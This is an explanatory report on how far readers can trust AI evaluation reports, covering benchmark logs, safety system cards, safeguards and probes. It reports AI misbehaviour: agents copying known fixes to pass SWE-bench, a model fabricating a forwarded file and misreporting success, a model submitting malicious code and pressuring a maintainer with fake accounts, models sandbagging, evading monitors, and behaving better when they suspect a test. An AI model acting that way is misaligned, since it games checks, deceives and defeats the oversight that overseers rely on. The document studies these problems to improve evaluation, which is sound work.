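The Terminal Bench subset has only 48 tasks, so that gap is less than two tasks. The airline gap is much larger, and the guide doesn't explain it. The card's scores are higher on some tests and lower on others, so NVIDIA probably wasn't picking the flattering numbers. It may have re-run some tests and updated only one page. A user who re-runs the airline tasks and gets 66% will match one NVIDIA document but be ten points away from another.

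The recipe was also incomplete when the card came out, because NVIDIA's open tools didn't yet cover several agent tests, including SWE-bench Verified under OpenHands and a web-browsing test. For these, NVIDIA had used either the official open-source code or internal software that it planned to release. The model needs at least eight H100 processors, so few readers could run any of the tests on their own machines.

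Hermes 4, which Nous Research released in August 2025, is easier to check on an ordinary computer. The team published every answer the models gave during testing, including separate collections for competing models such as DeepSeek R1. A reader can download the answers, apply a different parser and recalculate the score. For the tests that Nous Research built in its own framework, the logs also record which text the parser took as the answer and which candidates it rejected. In its announcement, Nous Research said the report "sets a new standard for transparency in benchmarking."

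The technical report lists the engine version, the chips, the sampling settings and the number of answers per question. It also discloses that Hermes 4 had a limit of 40,960 tokens on reasoning and programming tests, while DeepSeek R1 had its full 163,840. The difference favours DeepSeek if anything, and DeepSeek did score higher on most of the tests. Sam Paech, who created the writing and emotional-intelligence tests the team used, independently verified the largest model's results on them. For the other scores, readers have to trust that the published answers came from the released weights, or generate new ones and compare.

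### Hobbyist cards

A low-budget project can publish a useful package. The user closestfriend trained an adapter for philosophy and creative writing in about 36 minutes, on rented computing that cost roughly $3. The card, *Brie Llama 3.2 3B* (closestfriend), reports that other models, acting as judges, chose the adapter's answers over the base model's in about 81% of comparisons on 57 prompts. The evaluation randomised the order of the two answers. The card names each judge, gives the number of prompts behind every percentage and points to the full results. It also warns that the model is less suited to factual questions, code and maths.

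These details let a reader reject one of the card's claims. The card says that the Llama adapter keeps its general abilities better than a related model built on Qwen, because it won 60% of comparisons outside its speciality and the Qwen version won 47%. But the counts are 9 out of 15 and 7 out of 15, a difference of only two tasks. The Qwen breakdown also adds up to only 14 tasks, which would make its rate 50%. Readers could not have noticed either problem if the card had given only percentages. Few people have probably checked, since the card showed seven downloads in the previous month.

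Another hobbyist card, which the hosting company FriendliAI mirrors, reports scores of 0.0 on two programming tests for an adapter built on Google's Gemma. The author includes standard errors, raw logs and a list of known limits. For example, the standard chat template didn't work with the harness, so the author wrote a custom one, and the sandbox was less isolated than those used for public leaderboards. A zero could mean that the model can't program or that the harness failed to extract its code, and readers could use the logs to tell which. The card's standard error of 0.0 is misleading because the usual formula always gives zero when every answer is wrong. After 164 failures in 164 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.8%.

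### Two outside runs of Spark-X2.5

Outside users sometimes publish evaluation packages. Vincebye and SafeAnd, for example, tested two Spark-X2.5 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and posted the results on Hugging Face as *Spark-X2.5 Math Reasoning*. They gave the exact model revisions, software versions, chip, seed and commands, and listed a scoring script and raw outputs. The larger model got 25% of 200 MATH-500 questions right.

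A second user then ran the same model on 100 MATH-500 questions and got 74%. The first run capped answers at 512 tokens and the second at 4,096. In the second run, 61% of the larger model's answers were longer than 512 tokens, so the first run probably cut off most of its answers. The second user also tested a compressed version of the model, and raising the cap from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens increased its score from 68% to 83% on the same questions.

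The runs also differed in their chips, engines, sampling and scoring, so the cap may not explain the whole gap between 25% and 74%. But the second user could suspect the cap immediately because the first post had stated it. The first poster accepted the criticism, called the original numbers a floor and said they couldn't do a new run because the evaluation environment was gone. Neither user had re-run the developer's evaluation, so this exchange doesn't confirm or refute the developer's published scores.

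The first post also compared an Intel chip with an NVIDIA chip. With the same prompts and seed, and no randomness in the sampling, the two led to the same final answer on only 15 of 20 questions.

Two of the post's other findings look doubtful. It reports that the larger model's accuracy fell from 60% to 1% when the numbers in GSM8K problems were changed, and suggests that the model relied on having seen the original numbers. But it doesn't say whether the correct answers were recalculated. If they weren't, a model that solved every altered problem would score close to zero. The post also reports that 60% of the larger model's answers were correct but had questionable reasoning. Since only 60% of its answers were correct in total, the classifier must have flagged every correct one. The same is true of the smaller model, at 35%. The published counts alone show that this classifier can't tell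 good reasoning from bad.

### A common format for run records

Harnesses save their results in different formats, so even well-documented runs are slow to compare. Batzner and colleagues found 31 reporting formats in their collection. Their project, Every Eval Ever, offers a shared format and a public database. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

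Each record is a structured text file on one evaluation run. It lists who ran the test, whether they built the model, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings and the results. It also records whether higher or lower scores are better, which matters because a score of 0.31 could be good on a toxicity test and poor on a programming test. An optional second file stores the prompt, output and score for every question, and can include an agent's complete record of tool calls. Converters automatically translate logs from three popular harnesses into this format.

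The format accepts incomplete records and marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults, so the database can include old results that were poorly documented. The database also keeps conflicting results. For example, it lists both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, each with its harness. Contributors can correct a record only by adding an explicit correction. Automatic checks confirm that the required fields are present and have the right type, but they don't verify the scores, so a false result in the correct format would pass.

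### What the logs showed about SWE-bench

In September 2025, people reading coding agents' logs found that some agents had looked up answers to SWE-bench tasks. Each task came with a copy of the project's code from before the bug was fixed. Later changes were supposed to be hidden, but some were still there, including the official fixes. In one log, the agent noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

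Re-running the evaluation wouldn't have revealed the copying, because the script checks whether the repaired code passes its tests, and a copied fix passes too. Anyone who re-ran the script in the same environment would have got the same inflated score and taken it as confirmation. Only the record of the agent's steps shows where the fix came from.

Members of the SWE-bench team said on the forum Hacker News that the problem had affected a tiny fraction of runs and that they had corrected it. Another commenter pointed out that the team had described its search as quick and preliminary, and that it had no automatic way to check existing logs. Team members had read many logs but said that only recent models had started to do this. The logs had been available for download all along, but that evidently didn't help much until somebody read the relevant part. The team was now building a website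 to make them easier to browse.

The same problem came up in January 2026 with IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model with a surprisingly high SWE-bench score. Its developer had used an old version of the test environment but had published the agent's logs, and outsiders soon found that the agent had read later fixes. A commenter on Hacker News said that publishing the logs was a reason to assume an honest oversight, and signalling theory supports roughly the same inference. Another commenter replied that the researchers should have caught the problem by reading a single output.

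For some newer models, the share of runs that retrieve an existing fix is no longer tiny. Jain's 2026 study from the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an AI auditor to read 731 logs from Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the test. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in only 9%, so hiding the history would not have prevented most of the retrieval.

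When Jain closed off both routes and ran the test again, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks it had looked up, so the model could evidently solve most of them without help. Readers can see from the logs how the agent got its answers, but Jain needed the second run to measure how much looking them up had raised the score. Cursor sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and has its own benchmark, so it has some interest in making public tests look unreliable. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Cursor would be unlikely to invent that.

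### When a re-run confirms the wrong thing

A team can publish complete and accurate files and still mislead its readers. The simplest way is to report the best run instead of the average, which Chlebus lists among the field's bad habits. In the earlier example with 200 questions, scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The best of ten such runs will be about 2.4 points above the model's average, so a reader who re-runs the test will, on average, get a score that much lower. But two unselected runs can easily differ by 4 points, so the gap gives the reader no reason for suspicion. Averaging 16 re-runs would reduce the noise in the reader's result to 0.4 points and make the gap visible, but it would cost 16 times as much.

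Contamination is worse, because even a perfect re-run will return the same inflated score. Using recent questions is a partial defence. Nous Research limited LiveCodeBench to problems from August 2024 to May 2025, which would be too new for many older models to have seen. This isn't a complete defence for Hermes 4 itself, because some of its training data came from a version of DeepSeek R1 released at the end of that period. A better check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the model scores as well on them.

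A score can also change when the judge changes. In 2026, closestfriend gave the same Brie answers to four newer judge models, and the average preference for the adapter fell from 80.7% to 64.7%. The new judges' individual results ranged from 56.1% to 75.4%. Both averages therefore partly reflect the choice of judges. Reproducing the original number requires the original judges, and a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. closestfriend could make this comparison because the raw outputs had been saved. If only the scores had been kept, a new evaluation would have needed new answers, and random changes in those answers would have been mixed with the effect of changing judges.

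Finally, the team may have tested a different version from the one it released. This can happen when a team tests the full-precision model and users download a compressed one. NVIDIA's card (2026) for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning handles this well by giving scores for both. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, for example, the full-precision model scored 39.33 and the compressed one 36.47.

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is the best-known failure of this kind. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its announcement said the score came from an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation, but the version people could download was a different one. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons with their prompts, answers and votes, and said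 that Meta should have made the difference between versions clearer. Readers could see that the experimental version tended to write long, chatty answers full of emoji. When LMArena tested the released version a few days later, it came 32nd.

The votes for the experimental version were real, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed a mistake. Meta could have prevented the confusion by publishing an identifier for the tested weights next to the score, so that anyone could check it against the weights they downloaded. Readers would still have had to trust Meta about which weights it had tested, unless Meta used cryptographic methods to tie the result to the file.

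## Safety reports and methodology documents

A laboratory that has tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon can't safely publish the questions, the answers or the version of the model that gave them. It has to describe the work in prose, usually in a system card. Readers can't check the result themselves, as they could check a maths test score from the logs, so they have to decide how much of the description to believe.

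### From a threat to a release decision

Most safety claims in a system card depend on a series of steps. The developer describes a threat, chooses tests relevant to it, and tries to draw out the model's full ability, which testers call elicitation. It then reports the results, compares them with a threshold, describes its safeguards, and decides whether to release the model. One weak step can undermine the whole claim. For example, a low score means little if the testers used a version of the model that refused half the questions.

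Anthropic went through all of these steps in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. One of the card's main claims is that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached a lower threshold, CB-1, which covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training.

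Anthropic gathered evidence on CB-2 from expert red-teaming, trials in which participants planned attacks on paper, and two automated tests on biological sequences, run with Dyno Therapeutics. The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. If the generalists could match the specialists, the model might be able to substitute for rare expertise.

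The red-teamers and the participants in the attack-planning trials used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. They generally had web search and research tools. Anthropic never directly compared this version with the final one, but expected the two to be about equally capable. The helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or holding back on biology tasks, though Anthropic judged the effect too small to matter. The crop exercise and the automated CB-2 tests used the final version.

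Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. This could be luck, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five if all six teams were equally good. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

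In one of the automated tests, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and design better ones. Its designs beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and its predictions beat the 90th. But red-teamers saw few original ideas from it, and it tended to continue with plans after spotting flaws in them.

No single score determines whether the model has crossed CB-2. The model passed several of the "benchmarks of notable capability" that Anthropic had set for the automated tests. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, mainly because of its weak ideas and poor strategic judgement, but admitted that the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. For CB-1, Anthropic used its discretion to be more cautious, treating the model as CB-1 even though it scored 0.77 on one virology task, below the benchmark of 0.80.

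Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, programs that detect requests about advanced biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It released Mythos 5, which lacks those restrictions, only to vetted partners. Anthropic rated the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. It thought a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

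| Step | What a reader can check | What a reader must trust | What Anthropic withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Whether the definition matches the company's published policy | That it covers the most serious dangers | Detailed attack scenarios |
| Tests | The number and background of participants | That these were the right tests and people | The test questions and sequences |
| Elicitation | The stated tools and limits on time and computing | That the helpful-only version did its best | The helpful-only version |
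| Results | Whether the conclusions fit the reported scores | The graders' marks | The teams' plans and the model's answers |
| Threshold | The wording, and the arguments for and against | The final judgement | Most of the internal discussion |
| Safeguards and release | That Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model | How rarely the classifiers miss one | The details of the classifiers |

Withholding test data can also make the evidence better. Dyno never published its sequences, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training, but this also means no one else can re-run the test.

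A system card may also depend on other documents. Anthropic says its cards cover what a new model changes, while separate Risk Reports assess the overall danger from all its models, so someone who reads only the card sees an update to an argument made elsewhere. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims. Critics could challenge each claim separately, which is easier than arguing with a single verdict of "low risk".

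### What a methodology document should contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for describing tests like these. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, though most of it would work for other dangers too. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

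| Group | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the results that would establish it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, where the marking rules came from, and how people or models applied them |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to get its best performance |
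| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was no such group |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, predictions, time allowed for review, and disagreements |

Not every criterion applies to every test. If people mark the answers, for example, the developer can skip the three questions about automatic marking.

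Some of STREAM's criteria cover problems that readers are unlikely to look for. OpenAI based one test for its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory procedures, but made the questions open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could no longer compare the new score with older ones, so they needed to know about the change. STREAM also covers how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, because a team working to a commercial deadline may not have had time to investigate a strange result.

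Anthropic's account of the RNA test covers much of this list well. Anthropic gives the time and computing limits, the number of attempts and the scoring measures, and describes where the 57 human participants came from. It also explains why it had started looking at two further measures, which separated recent models better. For the virology tests, however, it mostly refers readers to earlier system cards. The biggest omission is that Anthropic doesn't state what result would have put the model over CB-2. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the biology section of the November card for Mythos 5.2, although he agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

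McCaslin and colleagues propose that public reports omit any detail that could help an attacker. The developer would instead show the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report, so readers would know that someone outside the company had seen it.

A developer could meet every STREAM criterion while describing a bad test, because STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, though following it makes a bad test easier to recognise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. All three were weak on examples of test material and on full lists of elicitation conditions. Sample questions are difficult to publish safely in this field, but a list of elicitation conditions would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

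### Results before and after safeguards

Suppose two models each answer 10 of 100 dangerous questions with their safeguards on. Without safeguards, the first could answer 15 and the second 90. A report with only the scores with safeguards on would make them look equally safe, even though a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, would give an attacker six times as many answers from the second model.

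Results from testing a model without its safeguards show how much harm the model could do if every protection failed, but not whether the protections work. A developer that reports only a low ability score may also not know whether its safeguards would work on its next, more capable model.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argued that companies should publish both kinds of result. Their comparison, posted by the safety research group FAR.AI, found that few did:

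- **OpenAI** reported both for its o1 model.
- **Anthropic** tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't define the term, and gave no results with safeguards.
- **Google** reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.
- **Meta** wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 in malicious users' abilities, with almost no detail.
- **Alibaba** had only basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5.
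- **DeepSeek** had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

In a small experiment, they also tested four models on chemistry questions that were related to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the mild questions right, so a knowledge test alone would have rated them about equal. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers used the mild questions as a substitute because they had no access to versions without safeguards, and their cut-offs for "risky" were only illustrative.

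The comparison was already out of date when it appeared in July 2025. It included a complaint that OpenAI had not yet published a card for o3, but OpenAI had done so in April. DeepSeek's missing safety evaluation followed in September 2025, when *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper that included one. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better with its risk control system. These ratings compare R1 with and without that safeguard, but they don't show the worst case, because R1 had already had some safety training.

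The current cards show that a developer can test at least three versions of a model, not just "before" and "after" versions. A helpful-only version shows what an attacker might get if all refusals failed. The normally trained model, without outside filters, shows how the model itself behaves. The full product, with classifiers and monitoring, shows what users encounter.

Anthropic used all three in its June card and stated which configuration each test involved. In the cyber tests, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at exploiting security flaws, but Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept passing the work to that model. A reader who saw only Fable's scores would conclude that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one. The card also reports results from people who tried to break the safeguards, including the UK AI Security Institute (a government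 body) and participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

For most of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI ran the trained model without outside filters to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. It also tested jailbreaks this way, and noted that this measures only one layer of protection. But it tested Astra's responses to users under 18 with the relevant protections switched on. Neighbouring tables may therefore describe the model with different protections, and a reader who compares them without checking could easily be misled.

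A model's refusal rate can look disappointing even when its developer recognises the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires extra safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the largest of the three refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. The same model answered 99% of the harmless prompts. A developer can easily raise the refusal rate on high-risk prompts by making the model refuse more of everything, so safeguard results should always include both rates.

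### What recent reports contain

Anthropic's June card has a reported length of 319 pages, which matches its contents list. Only about 16 of those pages cover chemical and biological tests, including the whole case on CB-2. The alignment assessment takes up 119 pages, 36 of which discuss whether the assessment is reliable. Another 56 pages cover general abilities such as coding, and 34 cover the model's possible welfare.

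OpenAI's Astra card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems, a project that turns model cards into trading cards. It opens with a seven-point summary of the most important safety findings, good and bad, which takes a few minutes to read. By the end of September, OpenAI had added appendices on two smaller models and a set of always-on agents called dots. The September 3 version had none of these appendices, so citations of the card should include the version's date.

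Google divides its evidence between documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks. The *Frontier Safety Framework Report* found that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. A reader who opens only the model card will miss most of the reasoning, so comparing the card's length with that of Anthropic's single document would be unfair.

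xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card only the following month, after people had started using the model. Late evidence can still be accurate, but it can't help anyone decide whether to rely on the model at launch. The Free Systems collection, which has 28 cards from nine laboratories, includes a more recent xAI card for Grok 4.6. It also has cards for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so these developers do now publish documents of this general kind. Being in the collection says nothing about how thorough the safety tests were. A document can go by the name "model card" and consist mainly of benchmark scores.

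The numbers in two reports may not be comparable even when they come from the same company. In June, graders estimated that the crop-disease plans made with Mythos 5 would have taken 72.5 working days without it. In November, according to Mowshowitz, the figure for the newer Mythos 5.2 was 15 days. The figure was lower because Anthropic had used a different exercise, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), not because the model had become worse. Opus 5.5 scored 8.4 days on the same exercise, so the November figure can usefully be compared with that one but not with June's.

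### Reports on open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and it loses control of most safeguards. Users can leave out any classifier that runs alongside the model, and they can train the model further until it stops refusing. Tests with safeguards on are therefore a poor measure of what a determined user could do, so the developer has to judge the release mainly by what the model can do without safeguards.

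Meta published a preparedness report with Code World Model, an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code that it released in September 2025. Meta tested the model for the possible catastrophic risks listed in its safety framework, and also for misaligned behaviour. It concluded that the model posed no severe risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem, and gave this as its reason for releasing the weights. Meta had offered little more than one vague sentence for Llama 3.1, a much larger model.

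Thinking Machines, an American AI company, went further in testing what happens without refusals. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the company's decision to release two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company ran its own tests on weapons, cybersecurity and general misuse, including harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI examined weapons and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

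The company then fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and cyber tests again. The scores remained comparable to those of other open-weight models. If refusals had been hiding a dangerous ability, the scores should have risen well above that level. This is much better evidence than a high refusal rate, because a malicious user would first try to remove the refusals.

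Training a model to stop refusing reveals what it already knows, but a user with a collection of specialist papers could also try to teach it something new, and the post describes no test of that. The post also gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the variants came to the strongest open-weight models. The outside testers' findings appear only in the company's summary.

Meta and Thinking Machines both asked whether their model would add to the risk from models that people can already download. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. Over many releases, however, the accepted level of danger can rise. Suppose each developer may release a model 2% more dangerous than any already available, because 2% seems immaterial. After 35 releases, the danger has doubled (1.02^35 ≈ 2), and no developer has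 broken the rule. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models isn't enough, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. The company hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each step towards open weights.

### Findings that hurt the developer

Readers have good reason to believe a developer that reports something embarrassing, because a developer that was slanting its results would probably have left it out. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, in which it called the model's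 conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic was frank about a product it was selling, but it could hardly have concealed the incident, because the institute had run the test and published its own investigation the same month. A company in that position may do better to disclose the behaviour itself than to leave it to others. Anthropic's assessment is good evidence of what the model did, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would have reported the same behaviour if only its own staff had seen it.

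Admissions about private tests are more informative in that respect. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI relies on reading the model's written reasoning as a safety measure, so this finding undermines one of its own protections, and outsiders would have struggled to discover it. Anthropic disclosed in September that Claude Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

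Unflattering findings can serve the developer's interest. Anthropic's June card describes how Mythos 5 claimed to have tested some work from start to finish when it hadn't, and how it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Both incidents appear in a section where Anthropic argues that the model can't yet replace its researchers. Being able to replace them would have put the model over another threshold. The model's poor judgement in biology likewise helped keep it below CB-2. How much credit a developer deserves for disclosing a bad result therefore depends partly on which conclusion the result supports.

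Candid reports can also show a company changing its mind. In June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "very low". By late September, it had raised the rating to "low" in the Opus 5.5 card. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have had little reason to raise it. Neither rating has a number attached, so outsiders can't tell how much the estimate rose.

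### The developer's choice of tests

A developer decides which dangers to test for, which tests to use and where to set the threshold, and it can change these decisions later. The contents page of Anthropic's August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for such changes, particularly when models become too capable for the old tests. But a reader who sees "below the threshold" in two successive reports should check that the threshold stayed the same.

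Outside testers help with this, though the developer may edit what they write. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, drafted a summary for the system card under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR explains this at the top of its post, so readers can take it into account.

Readers also can't detect some mistakes in prose that they could find in code. In June, Anthropic corrected its description of BenchCAD, a test from the card's section on images and documents. The original description included a grading change that staff hadn't yet made when they ran the test, and readers couldn't have detected this from the text. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publication because of a misconfiguration. Both companies deserve credit for dating and explaining their corrections.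 But readers learned of the errors only because the developers found them, and nobody knows how many others remain.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest and complete report can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure doesn't measure whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

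Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of tests, the testers will measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%.

Users who never arouse the model's suspicion will see misbehaviour 20% of the time, about eleven times the published rate. If the model instead behaves the same whether or not it is suspicious, the published rate is right and the 96% doesn't matter. A safety report needs to estimate how much the model's behaviour changes when it is suspicious.

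Testers could look separately at the cases where the model suspected nothing. In 1,000 tests there would be only 40 of these, so a measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Those 40 cases might also be unusual in other ways, such as being the simplest tasks with the fewest opportunities to misbehave.

A more direct method is to tell the model it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very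 tentative, and the large drop comes from a single artificial task. If the result holds more widely, a low rate of cheating in a system card would be much less reassuring for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic has been fairly open about the problem. Its cards measure evaluation awareness, and its August Risk Report lists the possibility of underestimating it as a limitation. The share of test transcripts where such awareness appeared to shape a choice rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that the newer card gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers know they should trust the good results less, but not how much less. The 43% is compatible with the institute's 96%, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the idea.

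Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a benchmark that measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. This contamination happened during the test rather than through the training data, where a reader would expect it.

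When a model suspects it is being tested, bad results are more reliable than good ones, because a model that misbehaves during a suspected test is unlikely to behave better unobserved. Improvements are much harder to interpret. In the UK institute's replay of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked the software project less often than Mythos 5 had, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or just better at recognising the scenario.

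## Probe reports

A probe report may cover behavioural probes, activation probes or both. A behavioural probe uses only the model's answers to prompts about one trait, such as refusal, flattery or deception, while an activation probe uses the model's internal activations. Answers alone can't show whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, but people who have the weights can also look for evidence in its activations. If a team announces only that its "deception probe" found nothing, readers can't tell which kind it used.

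### Behavioural probes

The simplest behavioural probes are lists of questions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures evaluation awareness, has 20. A model reads a transcript and, for each question, judges whether the conversation came from a test or from real use. The transcript's score is the share of "test" answers. Seventeen of the questions are direct. The other three are about clues, such as whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally, because the word "evaluation" in a question might affect the answer.

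Other behavioural probes give the model a task. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents 477 everyday computer tasks that put an agent under some pressure, each paired with a version without the pressure. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user that the label was unreadable. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run got the higher score for completing the task. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. Among the runs it could classify, it found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and in none of Claude Opus 5's. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the nine models tested, so readers have good reason to want to see its individual verdicts.

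The results of a behavioural probe can depend on the scoring method. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 open-weight models under several framings, such as "this is a hypothetical situation". Scoring the responses by keyword search showed one significant change in compliance across 140 comparisons, while scoring them with a language model showed 21.

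### How an activation probe works

Suppose a team wants to detect lies told by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

1. The team collects examples of the model's replies and labels each one honest or a lie.
2. It runs the model over each example and records the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the reply. They form a vector *h*, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers.
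3. It fits the score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its own weight in *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until lies score high and honest replies score low.
4. It tests the probe on held-out examples, which played no part in the training.

For example, with two activations *h* = (2, −1), weights *w* = (0.8, 0.5) and *b* = −0.3, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the score is about 0.69. Some researchers skip the fitting and use the difference between the two groups' average activations as *w*.

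The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, with ties counting as half. For example, if three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

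### Ruling out easier explanations

A high AUROC shows that the activations differ between the two groups of examples. The difference might come from lying, or from a phrase that happens to appear in most of the lies.

One control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The resulting AUROC shows how well a probe can do by chance. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder version for probes of grammar. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this measure to AUROC, shuffling labels only among states at the same position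 so that the control keeps any clue that position provides. All 50 of its main probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

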